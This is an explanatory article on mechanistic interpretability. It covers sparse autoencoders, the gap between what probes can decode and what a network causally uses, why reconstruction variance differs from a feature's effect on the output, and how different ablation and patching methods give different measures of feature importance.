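# Which features matter for a neural network's behaviour: functional importance and redundancy

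## What is a feature, and how can a network carry one it does not use?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network by analysing its internal computation. Researchers usually break that computation down into features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that track something recognisable in the input, such as the past tense or an unclosed bracket. Finding a feature in a network does not show that it matters for the network's behaviour. A pattern can track some property of the text almost perfectly, and deleting it may still leave the output unchanged.

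### Activations and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each position, the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The network has a stack of layers between input and output, and each layer computes a vector (a list of numbers), called the activation, at each position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily, this vector has 768 entries.

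Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the activation behaves like a running total. Each block of the network has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector already there. In a slightly simplified version of the notation in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a vector h passes through a block like this:

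u = h + Attention(h), and then h′ = u + MLP(u)

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because each block adds its output to the stream, that output stays there until another block cancels it, so information can reach the last layer without any block having used it.

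Most of this research defines a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors. If w is a vector of length one in that direction, its dot product with an activation (the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products) measures how much of the feature is present. The definition rests on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces, meaning lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents.

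If features are directions, 768 numbers can represent more than 768 of them. A 768-dimensional space can fit only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can fit vastly more at nearly right angles, and these features interfere only a little as long as few are active at once. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes this as superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Single neurons are then poor units of analysis because each one takes part in many features.

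### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo superposition. In the standard version that Braun and colleagues take as their baseline, an encoder multiplies an activation a by a matrix W, adds a constant vector b, and sets every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU:

f = ReLU(Wa + b)

The vector f has one entry for each feature in the SAE's dictionary. For GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues used a dictionary of 46,080 features, sixty times the width of the residual stream. Training pushes most entries of f to zero on any given input, which is what "sparse" refers to. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up dictionary directions, the rows of a matrix D, each weighted by its entry in f, plus another constant vector c:

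â = Dᵀf + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss small, while the language model itself stays frozen:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes every active feature by adding up the feature values, and φ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula does not depend on how the language model later uses a.

Three measurements are common in work with SAEs. The first, L0, is the average number of features active per input position. The second, cross-entropy loss, measures how well the language model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. The third is the increase in that loss when â replaces a, which measures how much predictive ability the SAE loses. One of the standard SAEs that Braun and colleagues trained, in the middle of GPT-2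 small, had an L0 of about 69 and raised the loss by 0.145, from 3.139. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from about 4.3% to about 3.7%.

KL divergence compares whole probability distributions. If P is the original model's distribution over next tokens v and Q the altered model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) )

with the sum running over the vocabulary (some authors swap P and Q, which changes the value). The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. It picks up changes that cross-entropy misses: if an intervention leaves the correct token's probability alone but reshuffles all the wrong ones, the cross-entropy doesn't move and the KL divergence does.

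### Information that nothing reads

In the simplest case, a feature goes unused because the next matrix maps its direction to zero. Suppose the next step of the network multiplies the activation h by a matrix M, and n is a direction with Mn = 0. Then M(h + kn) = Mh for any number k. The direction n lies in the null space of M, and *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) notes that a component of the input in that space has no effect on the matrix's output.

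Suppose a network has a two-number activation h = (x, t), where t is 1 if the sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise, and every later weight on t is zero. Anyone inspecting h could read the tense from it without error. Training an SAE on h would also favour learning a tense feature, because t varies and the loss penalizes failing to reproduce it. Yet deleting t would not change the network's output.

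Real weights are seldom exactly zero, but they can nearly cancel even very large activations, so an activation's size is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. A few coordinates of a transformer's activations often grow to enormous values. *Which the Eye Fears* looked at four language models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, in which these values peaked at between 280 and almost 4,000. It found that these coordinates lie, much more than the others do, in directions that some of the attention weights map almost to zero.

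A component in a direction that no later weight reads can still affect the output, because transformers rescale the activation by its overall size before each part reads it. If the component is large, the rescaling shrinks everything else. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined SAE features that lie largely in the null space of the unembedding matrix, where they should have no direct effect on the logits. Ablating some of them (overwriting their activity with a constant) changed the entropy of the output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, far more than ablating random directions did. To count as unused, a feature must therefore also have no effect through this rescaling.

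*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) separates reading from writing in SAE features. The encoder determines when a feature switches on, and the decoder determines what it adds to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng picked features whose decoder direction lines up with a coherent group of output tokens, set each feature to zero, and measured the change in its top token's logit. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. For comparison features that were active at the same position and matched for size but lacked this alignment, the medians were 0.02 to 0.13. This test covers only one token's logit, and Liu and Deng point out that a feature can work by redirecting attention instead. Still, two features can add equally large vectors to the residual stream and have very different effects on the output.

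### The probing experiments

Researchers encountered this gap between carrying information and using it well before SAEs became popular, when they worked with probes. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as the tense of a sentence, from a frozen network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not rely on it.

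Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested that step by training networks on data in which the property could not help with the task, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither). For tense, they kept only the training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Then they probed for tense on ordinary sentences. In one of their recurrent networks, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same network trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data and 50% for guessing. Results were similar for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

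The information about tense came partly from the ready-made word vectors the networks had started from. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the full data from random word vectors instead, probing accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. But it was still about equal whether or not the task could use tense. In an artificial task with strings of letters, they scattered one letter at random through the data, and a probe could still tell well above chance which strings contained it.

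These were older and simpler networks than today's language models. For transformers, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an account of how training puts such features there. They split the training signal that shapes an activation into three parts:

- direct learning, where the feature helps to predict the very next token;
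- pre-caching, where later positions look back and use it;
- circuit sharing, where the network computes a feature at one position because the same weights need it at another.

They tried this on a transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any moment, some squares do not affect which moves are legal next. Probes recovered those squares less well than the relevant ones, but better than chance. The direct part of the signal made no detectable contribution to representing them, but the other two parts did. "Useless" in their title means useless for predicting the next token. A pre-cached feature is still used later in the text, whereas circuit sharing can leave behind a copy that the network never uses.

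Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires intervening on the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that fills in words from context on both sides. They used iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear probe for a property, removes the directions the probe relied on from the activations, and repeats with a new probe until none does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The figures below are percentages for final-layer activations with the target word visible to BERT. Word accuracy in this setting was about 94% before any removal.

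| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe easily found phrase boundaries in BERT, but removing them changed the model's predictions no more than removing random directions did, with a KL divergence of 0.01 in both cases. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample. Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still carries them at the end without using them. When the target word was hidden, however, removing the two kinds of boundary at the last layer did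 lower accuracy slightly, by 0.8 and 1.5 points from 57.7.

The large drops at the top of the table have held up less well. To erase the dependency labels, the procedure had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which would badly damage the model almost regardless of what those dimensions encoded. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and found that, for two of them, random removal did more harm than targeted removal. They then used LEACE, which provably erases all linear information about a property and here needed to remove only one direction per class. Word accuracy fell to 86.8%, 71.0% and 90.2%, while random removal left it near 94%. BERT therefore does use syntactic information, but its accuracy depends on it much less than the original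 figures implied. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase-boundary cases.

### Newer tests, and an objection

The same gap appears in much larger models. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found directions in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track the model's uncertainty about the next token, then pushed the activations along them. Across a range of 0.93 nats (the natural-log unit of entropy), the actual uncertainty changed by only 0.04 to 0.06. Pushing along directions for surprise changed surprise by about as much as intended, so the method can have an effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which features feed a probe and which feed the model's output. Ablating the features that fed only the probe flipped the output in 0% of cases for all four concepts studied, including toxicity and sentiment. Ablating those that fed only the output flipped it in 100% of cases,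 which is less surprising given how they were chosen.

A network can also fail to use information when it would have helped. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a model's last layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the trials where the model had picked a wrong one from a set of candidates. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them.

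The cleanest setting is an artificial task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where a closing bracket must match the most recent open one. A probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream. Yet on the harder versions of the task, removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy, while blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 0.97 on a scale of 0 to 1. Blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. Calling the depth direction "unused" may still be too strong, because further interventions suggested that the attention mechanism uses the depth and distance directions to select which positions to attend to.

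Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects more generally that deleting the direction a probe found usually does not delete the information. Suppose a network stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. If that copy is removed, the old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second without loss. If the rest of the network was reading only the second copy, its output doesn't change, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network did not use y.

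In Jiang's small sequence models, probes retrained after one direction was deleted nearly always recovered their original accuracy. On two tasks, tracking the parity of a bit string and composing permutations, this deletion reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then applied iterative nullspace projection, the erasure method from the BERT experiments. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, the models lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with less than 4% when random subspaces of the same size were erased. The models therefore relied on the information for most of their performance, even though it had seemed unused when only one direction was deleted. The opposite happened in only one training run, where a new probe performed at chance after the erasure but the model still solved the task.

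Finding no effect from removing one direction, including the one for bracket depth, therefore tells us little until a newly trained probe also fails to find the feature. For any feature found by a probe or an SAE, Jiang's pair of copies leaves open whether the output depends on it and whether other features can do the same job, so that deleting any one of them changes nothing.

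## Why do features that explain variance in activations differ from features that drive behaviour?

The SAE's training loss doesn't measure how the language model uses an activation, so a feature can explain a lot of the variance and have no effect on the output, or explain little of it and have a large effect.

### A two-number example

Suppose a network's activation is a pair of independent numbers (u, v), both with mean zero. The variance of u is 99 and the variance of v is 1, but the rest of the network uses only v. Now suppose we must compress the activation by keeping one number and replacing the other with its mean.

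Minimizing squared error means keeping u. This leaves an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, so the compressed version explains 99% of the variance. But v is now zero on every input, so the network gives the same output whatever the input was. Keeping v instead explains only 1% of the variance but preserves the output exactly.

This can happen even when the network makes some use of u. If its next step computes wu + v, dropping u adds 99w² to the average squared error of the result, and dropping v adds 1. So v matters more to the result when w is below about 0.1, even though u has 99 times the variance of v.

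A direction's contribution depends on its variance multiplied by the square of its gain, the factor by which later weights scale it. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, give the same product for the matrix that produces the logits. If that matrix scales one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error in the second.

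Variance also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we multiply v by 100 and divide the weight that reads it by 100, the output stays the same on every input, but v now has a variance of 10,000 and accounts for 99% of the total. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) makes the general point that any invertible linear change of coordinates leaves a model's behaviour unchanged if the later weights compensate for it, even though it can change the distances between activations.

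### The general formula

Let h be the activation at some layer and h + d the SAE's reconstruction of it, so d is the error. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation, with one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation coordinate. It includes everything the later layers do to a small change, including the rescaling by overall size, so for a small d the logits change by Jd.

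Call the change in token i's logit δᵢ and its original probability pᵢ. After the softmax, the new probability is proportional to pᵢ·exp(δᵢ), which gives

KL(P‖Q) = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢδᵢ

For small changes, this is about half the variance of δ across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and indeed leaves the probabilities unchanged. The variance can be written as δᵀFδ, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. This matrix has the probabilities on its diagonal, minus the products pᵢpⱼ everywhere. It is the Fisher information of the output, a standard measure of how fast a distribution changes as its parameters (here the logits) change. Substituting Jd for δ gives

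KL(P‖Q) ≈ ½ dᵀHd, with H = JᵀFJ

The formula has no term linear in d because the KL divergence is zero when d is zero and is never negative. The formula covers only one prediction, but an error at one position can also change later predictions, and each of those adds a term with its own J and F.

Squared error, dᵀd, ranks errors in the same order as dᵀHd only if H is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the output is equally sensitive in every direction. In the two-number example, H is zero except in the entry for v. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) derives the same matrix and concludes that two activations can be close in ordinary distance but have very different effects on the output, or be far apart but have similar effects. It does not measure how often this happens.

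H also changes from one input to the next. Suppose only two tokens are plausible. If the model gives each a probability of one half, a small change δ in the gap between their logits has an effect of about ½ · 0.25 · δ². If it gives them 99% and 1%, the effect is ½ · 0.0099 · δ², about 25 times smaller. The same change to the logits may therefore matter much less on inputs where the model gives one token nearly all the probability than on inputs where it splits the probability more evenly.

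In real models, H is far from a multiple of the identity. At the output end, Picozzi studied models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found that the eigenvalues of a standardised Fisher matrix, which measure the sensitivities of successive directions, fall roughly as one over their rank between the 2nd and the 80th. At that rate, the 80th direction is a fortieth as sensitive as the 2nd. The imbalance was greatest in early and middle layers. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its final layer over 1,000 prompts and found that a few directions accounted for most of the effect.

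Picozzi tested the formula on small perturbations at three depths in 11 models, for a total of 99 measurements. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. In Pythia-410M, a small open language model, he then ran 303 ablations, each setting one active SAE feature to zero. The predicted and measured KL divergences had a rank correlation of 0.997. Ranking the same ablations by how strongly the feature was active gave 0.896, so activation strength alone predicted the KL divergence fairly well in this case. However, the ablations covered only 57 features from one SAE.

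### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes a small error, but SAE errors are often large. In one set of SAEs for Pythia models, discussed below, the error vector was more than half as long as the activation.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations in the middle of GPT-2 small along various directions, up to a distance of 101 (two real activations there are about 82 apart on average). The KL divergence typically stayed low over an initial plateau and then rose roughly linearly. A quadratic curve fitted on the plateau would therefore underestimate the effect of larger errors, while one fitted to the start of the rise would overestimate the effect further out. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found these plateaus around activations the model produced, but not around artificial ones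 assembled from SAE features. H measured at a real activation may therefore describe an unusually flat spot.

Thresholds inside the network can have a similar effect. A ReLU neuron that is switched off has a derivative of zero, so it contributes nothing to J. If the error is big enough to switch it on, the neuron affects the output through a path that H does not include. Picozzi also found that predictions became less accurate for larger changes. He used H to predict how much unwanted disturbance he could avoid by accounting for the output's sensitivity when choosing a steering step. As he increased the step size, the measured advantage fell from 92% of the predicted advantage to 86% and then 76%.

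### What happens when a reconstruction replaces the activation

The direct way to test how well an SAE preserves a model's behaviour is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the loss increases. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an early large SAE, with 16 million features, on GPT-4. It was a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number k of the largest feature values on each input and sets the rest to zero. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

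The same SAE scored 98.2% on the measure most people used at the time. That measure compares the loss increase from the SAE with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero, which makes the model perform very badly. If the original loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, a score of 98.2% would mean a loss of 2.18 with the SAE. Language models improve slowly with more compute, so a difference of 0.18 can correspond to most of the compute used in training.

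Gao and colleagues also found that reconstruction error can track the effect on behaviour. When they held the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the dictionary, squared error and the increase in loss followed a clean power law. But at the same squared error, TopK SAEs damaged GPT-2 small's predictions less than SAEs with other activation functions did. Squared error was therefore less reliable for comparing SAE designs than for comparing SAEs of the same design.

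In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the part of an activation that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves unexplained, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector from the original activation, and called the predictable part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. Linear error should contain features that a larger SAE could still learn. In the middle layers, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew from about 16,000 features to a million, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, nonlinear error made up about 12% of the activation's variance. If the trends continue, even an unlimited dictionary with the same number of active features would leave about 19% of the variance unexplained.

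To find out whether the model uses either part, Engels and colleagues added each one back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the lost predictive ability returned. Each part restored it roughly in proportion to its size, though linear error may have restored slightly more, so the model uses both. This result also limits how far the two-number example applies, because on this coarse division a larger error did more harm.

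The size of a change to an activation cannot fully explain its effect on the output. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed an earlier finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changes the next-token probabilities much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. This looked like a defect specific to SAEs, as though training made their errors fall in the most damaging directions.

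Lee and Heimersheim argued that comparing SAE errors with random ones was unfair. A random direction spreads its error evenly over all 768 dimensions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They drew two artificial activations with the same variances and correlations as the real ones, and used the difference between them as the error direction. At layer 6, these errors did about as much damage as SAE errors. The match varied considerably between layers, but the damage was generally closer to that of SAE errors than the damage from evenly spread errors was. Engels and colleagues summarise this work as showing that the effect disappears, a stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

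This reply also suggests that GPT-2 small, unlike the two-number example, is more sensitive on average in the directions where its activations vary most. By the formula, an evenly spread error of length s produces an average dᵀHd of s² times the average eigenvalue of H. Errors shaped like the activations changed the output more than evenly spread errors did. Features that explain a lot of variance in a trained model are therefore more likely than random directions to matter, but only on average.

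### How a high score can hide a large loss

The percentage of variance explained is also a weak measure because it depends on how much variance there was to begin with. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* compares TopK SAEs with eight active features per token in the middle layers of two Pythia models.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
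| Total variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Variance explained | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Loss with reconstruction, as a multiple of the original | 1.66 | 1.77 |

The larger model's reconstruction explains nearly all the variance, yet inserting it raises the loss by about 77%. Its squared error is almost four times the smaller model's, but the total variance is eighteen times as large, so the unexplained fraction is smaller. Variance explained can be inflated far more when a few coordinates of the activation are enormous. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33.0% of the variance outside the single dominant direction.

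The Pythia figures show that a reconstruction can explain 96% of the variance in activations and still badly damage the model. They do not show that larger models are harder to reconstruct faithfully. The uncertainty ranges for the two models' losses overlap, and each SAE had trained on only 10 million tokens, which may have left the larger model's SAE less well trained. With 32 active features and ten times the training data, the order reversed, and the loss was 1.10 times the original in the smaller model and 1.08 times in the larger. With eight active features, more training lowered the smaller model's loss from 1.66 to 1.33 times the original.

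Reconstruction scores are also a poor guide to what features do in combination. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours: copying, subject–verb agreement, and working out which of two named people receives something in a sentence. The correlations between the fraction of variance unexplained and the error in predicting features' joint effects lay between −0.11 and 0.03, so better reconstruction did not make those effects noticeably easier to predict.

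Near the output, the gains can be read directly from a matrix, so Xiao and Wilson could change the error measure without changing the information the SAE received. They trained one set of SAEs on the logits and another on the same signal with the gains removed, in three language models and 18 combinations of task and sparsity. The SAEs trained without the gains reconstructed the activation better in all 18 combinations, while those trained with the gains reconstructed the logits better in 17, so which SAE counted as more faithful depended almost entirely on the error measure.

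### The case for reconstruction

One reason to still train on squared error is that reducing it towards zero also reduces the change in output towards zero. This holds for small errors because dᵀHd is at most λdᵀd, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. The reverse does not hold, since SAEs trained on the output instead can leave the output nearly unchanged while their reconstructions are far from the original activations.

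Reconstruction also does not require deciding in advance which behaviour matters. H depends on the outputs measured and the inputs used, and a direction with no effect on ordinary web text might be essential for arithmetic or for a language missing from the sample. A dictionary trained to reproduce the whole activation can be used to answer questions that nobody had in mind during training.

Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues used their averaged Jacobian to divide Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 directions into 1,536 "live" and 768 "quiet" ones. In SAEBench, a standard set of SAE tests, probes limited to a few features did better on the live part alone than on the full activation. But they caution that quiet directions may still carry meaning and may matter in some contexts. Averaging the Jacobian makes it more likely that a quiet direction matters in some contexts, because opposite effects cancel. If a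 direction raises a token's logit in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the logit every time. Averaging H instead avoids this cancellation, because dᵀHd is never negative, but a direction that matters greatly on one input in a thousand will still receive a low score.

It is also uncertain whether weighting errors by their effect on the output finds the right features. Xiao and Wilson generated artificial data from 16 known directions and scored how closely an SAE's learned directions matched them, with 1 as a perfect match. When they combined the directions before applying the gains, training with the gains removed scored 0.84 and training on the logits scored 0.50. When they combined the directions in the logits' own coordinates, training with the gains removed scored 0.48 and training on the logits scored 0.84.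 Nobody knows which case better describes a real language model.

However, an SAE is guaranteed to keep all the information in the activations only if its error is close to zero, and Gao and colleagues point out that it could achieve this uselessly by storing a separate feature for every possible activation. An SAE with a limited number of active features must lose some information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that squared error allocates capacity by distance and does not measure whether a given property can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Squared error also gives little weight to rare features. If an SAE omits a feature that adds a vector of length m on a fraction f of inputs, the omission adds only about fm² to the average squared error. A feature active on one input in ten thousand must therefore be a hundred times as large as one that is always active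 to count equally, however much the output depends on it when it appears.

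## What does it mean to say that a feature matters?

Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it is important for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. This definition specifies which inputs to consider but not how to measure a feature's contribution. Researchers have measured it in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature.

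### Necessity and sufficiency

Let s be an input, x(s) the feature's value on that input, and Y(s, r) some measure of the output when the network runs on s with the feature set to r. The ordinary output is then Y(s, x(s)). If the feature is a direction w of length one in an activation h, setting it to r means replacing h with

h + (r − w·h)w

which changes the activation along w and leaves the rest alone. A feature is necessary if overwriting it changes the output:

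necessity = Y(s, x(s)) − Y(s, r)

In zero ablation r is zero, in mean ablation it is the feature's average over a dataset, and in resample ablation it is the feature's value on another random input. Activation patching takes r from a chosen second input s′, usually one that differs from s in a single respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the parts that store the language.

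A test of sufficiency starts from an input s′ on which the behaviour is absent and inserts the feature's value from s:

sufficiency = Y(s′, x(s)) − Y(s′, x(s′))

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first kind of patch noising and the second denoising, and stress that the two can give different results. Suppose the output needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising one restores the behaviour but noising one doesn't break it, so ablating them one at a time makes both look unimportant.

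Denoising can also make a late part seem responsible for what an earlier part did. In another of their examples, an attention head (one of the parallel units in a block's attention part) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the pair into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output restores the answer, but only because the attention head had already copied "Nobel" in the run that supplied the patch.

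A stricter test of sufficiency is to keep a set of parts and replace everything else. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) applied this test to sets of attention heads in Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter model kept about 70% of its accuracy when all heads outside one set were zeroed, but zeroing only that set reduced accuracy by less than 6%. The paper suggests that the network may have redundant heads, or that zeroing the other heads may have removed interference.

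### Sensitivity, direct effects and steering

Sensitivity is the derivative ∂Y/∂x at the feature's actual value, as in the Jacobian. It takes little compute, because one backward pass gives the derivative for every feature. Li and Janson (2024) object in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that a local measure like this can misjudge a part's overall importance in a highly nonlinear network.

A feature can also act on the output directly or through later parts. Suppose the output is g(x, b), where b is a later part that itself depends on x. Changing x to r then has two effects:

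total effect = g(x, b(x)) − g(r, b(r))

direct effect = g(x, b(x)) − g(r, b(x))

The direct effect of removing a feature is the change in the output when the later part is held at its original value. Suppose the output is g = x + b, where the later part is b = 2x. Removing x when x = 1 has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 3. If instead g = b, the direct effect is 0 and the total effect is 2. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so it doesn't show whether x acts on the output directly or only through b. Path patching does, because it changes what one chosen later part receives from x and leaves the other routes unchanged.

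Finally, some researchers judge a feature by its power to steer, which is the change in output from adding a chosen amount k to it:

steering effect = Y(s, x(s) + k) − Y(s, x(s))

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts SAE features by whether they mainly track the input or mainly affect the output, and selects the second kind for steering. Even then, the effect can vary between inputs and sometimes run opposite to the intended direction, according to earlier findings cited in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026). Steering is also weak evidence that the network uses a feature, because it can push the feature to values it never takes on real text.

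### One unit on which the definitions disagree

Suppose a unit computes y = min(x, 1), so y rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. On the input of interest, x is 3, and the mean of x over the dataset is 2.

| Test | Change in x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 3 to 0 | falls by 1 |
| Mean ablation | 3 to 2 | none |
| Gradient | a tiny change at 3 | none |
| Insertion into a run where x is 0 | 0 to 3 | rises by 1 |
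| Steering upwards | 3 to anything higher | none |
| Steering downwards by 2.5 | 3 to 0.5 | falls by 0.5 |

Halving x would also leave y at 1, so even a large partial ablation can miss the effect. A steering test on a toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) had a bug of this kind. It pushed a feature in the wrong direction, into a range where the final ReLU outputs zero, and measured an effect of exactly 0.0 for a feature that did affect the output.

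Zero and mean ablation disagree here because they remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In the example, an average of 2 is enough to produce y = 1. Zero ablation therefore shows that the unit needs x to be reasonably large, and mean ablation shows that changing x from 3 to 2 makes no difference on this input. Both results are correct, so a claim that x "matters" or "doesn't matter" is incomplete unless it says which ablation was used.

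### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is a popular replacement value because it is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for the network. Li and Janson describe two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that the network needed about this input, which is the effect an ablation is supposed to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or enter a state that never arose in training because the replaced part contradicts the others.

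Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the feature with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

r* = the r that minimises the average over s of loss(output with x = r, original output)

Like zero, mean and resample ablation, this removes all information about the particular input. No other method that does so can cause less damage. The damage from resampling, for example, is an average over many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest value. Any damage beyond the minimum must therefore come from the choice of replacement.

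For the min(x, 1) unit, suppose x is 0 on a third of inputs and 3 on the rest, which gives the required mean of 2. The average squared change in y is 2/3 for zero ablation, 4/9 for resampling and 1/3 for mean ablation. Replacing x with the best constant, 2/3, gives 2/9.

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification, a standard test for GPT-2 small. The model is given text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn. As a reference they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same text with different names.

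| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median part) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median part, then, about eight-ninths of the damage from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value, not from the loss of information. Optimal ablation, like mean ablation, measures only how much the network depends on a feature's variation. If a feature has the same value on every input, the best constant to replace it with is that value, so its measured importance is zero even if the network would fail without it.

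Work from 2026 suggests that the choice of replacement value matters more for some questions than for others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for grade-school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference well within the spread between repeated runs. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) removed the parts that its method had identified, and the results with zeros, means and resampled values were within seven points of each other. When it instead kept those parts and replaced everything else, the original prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. That test overwrites most of the network, so the replacement values can introduce false information in many more places.

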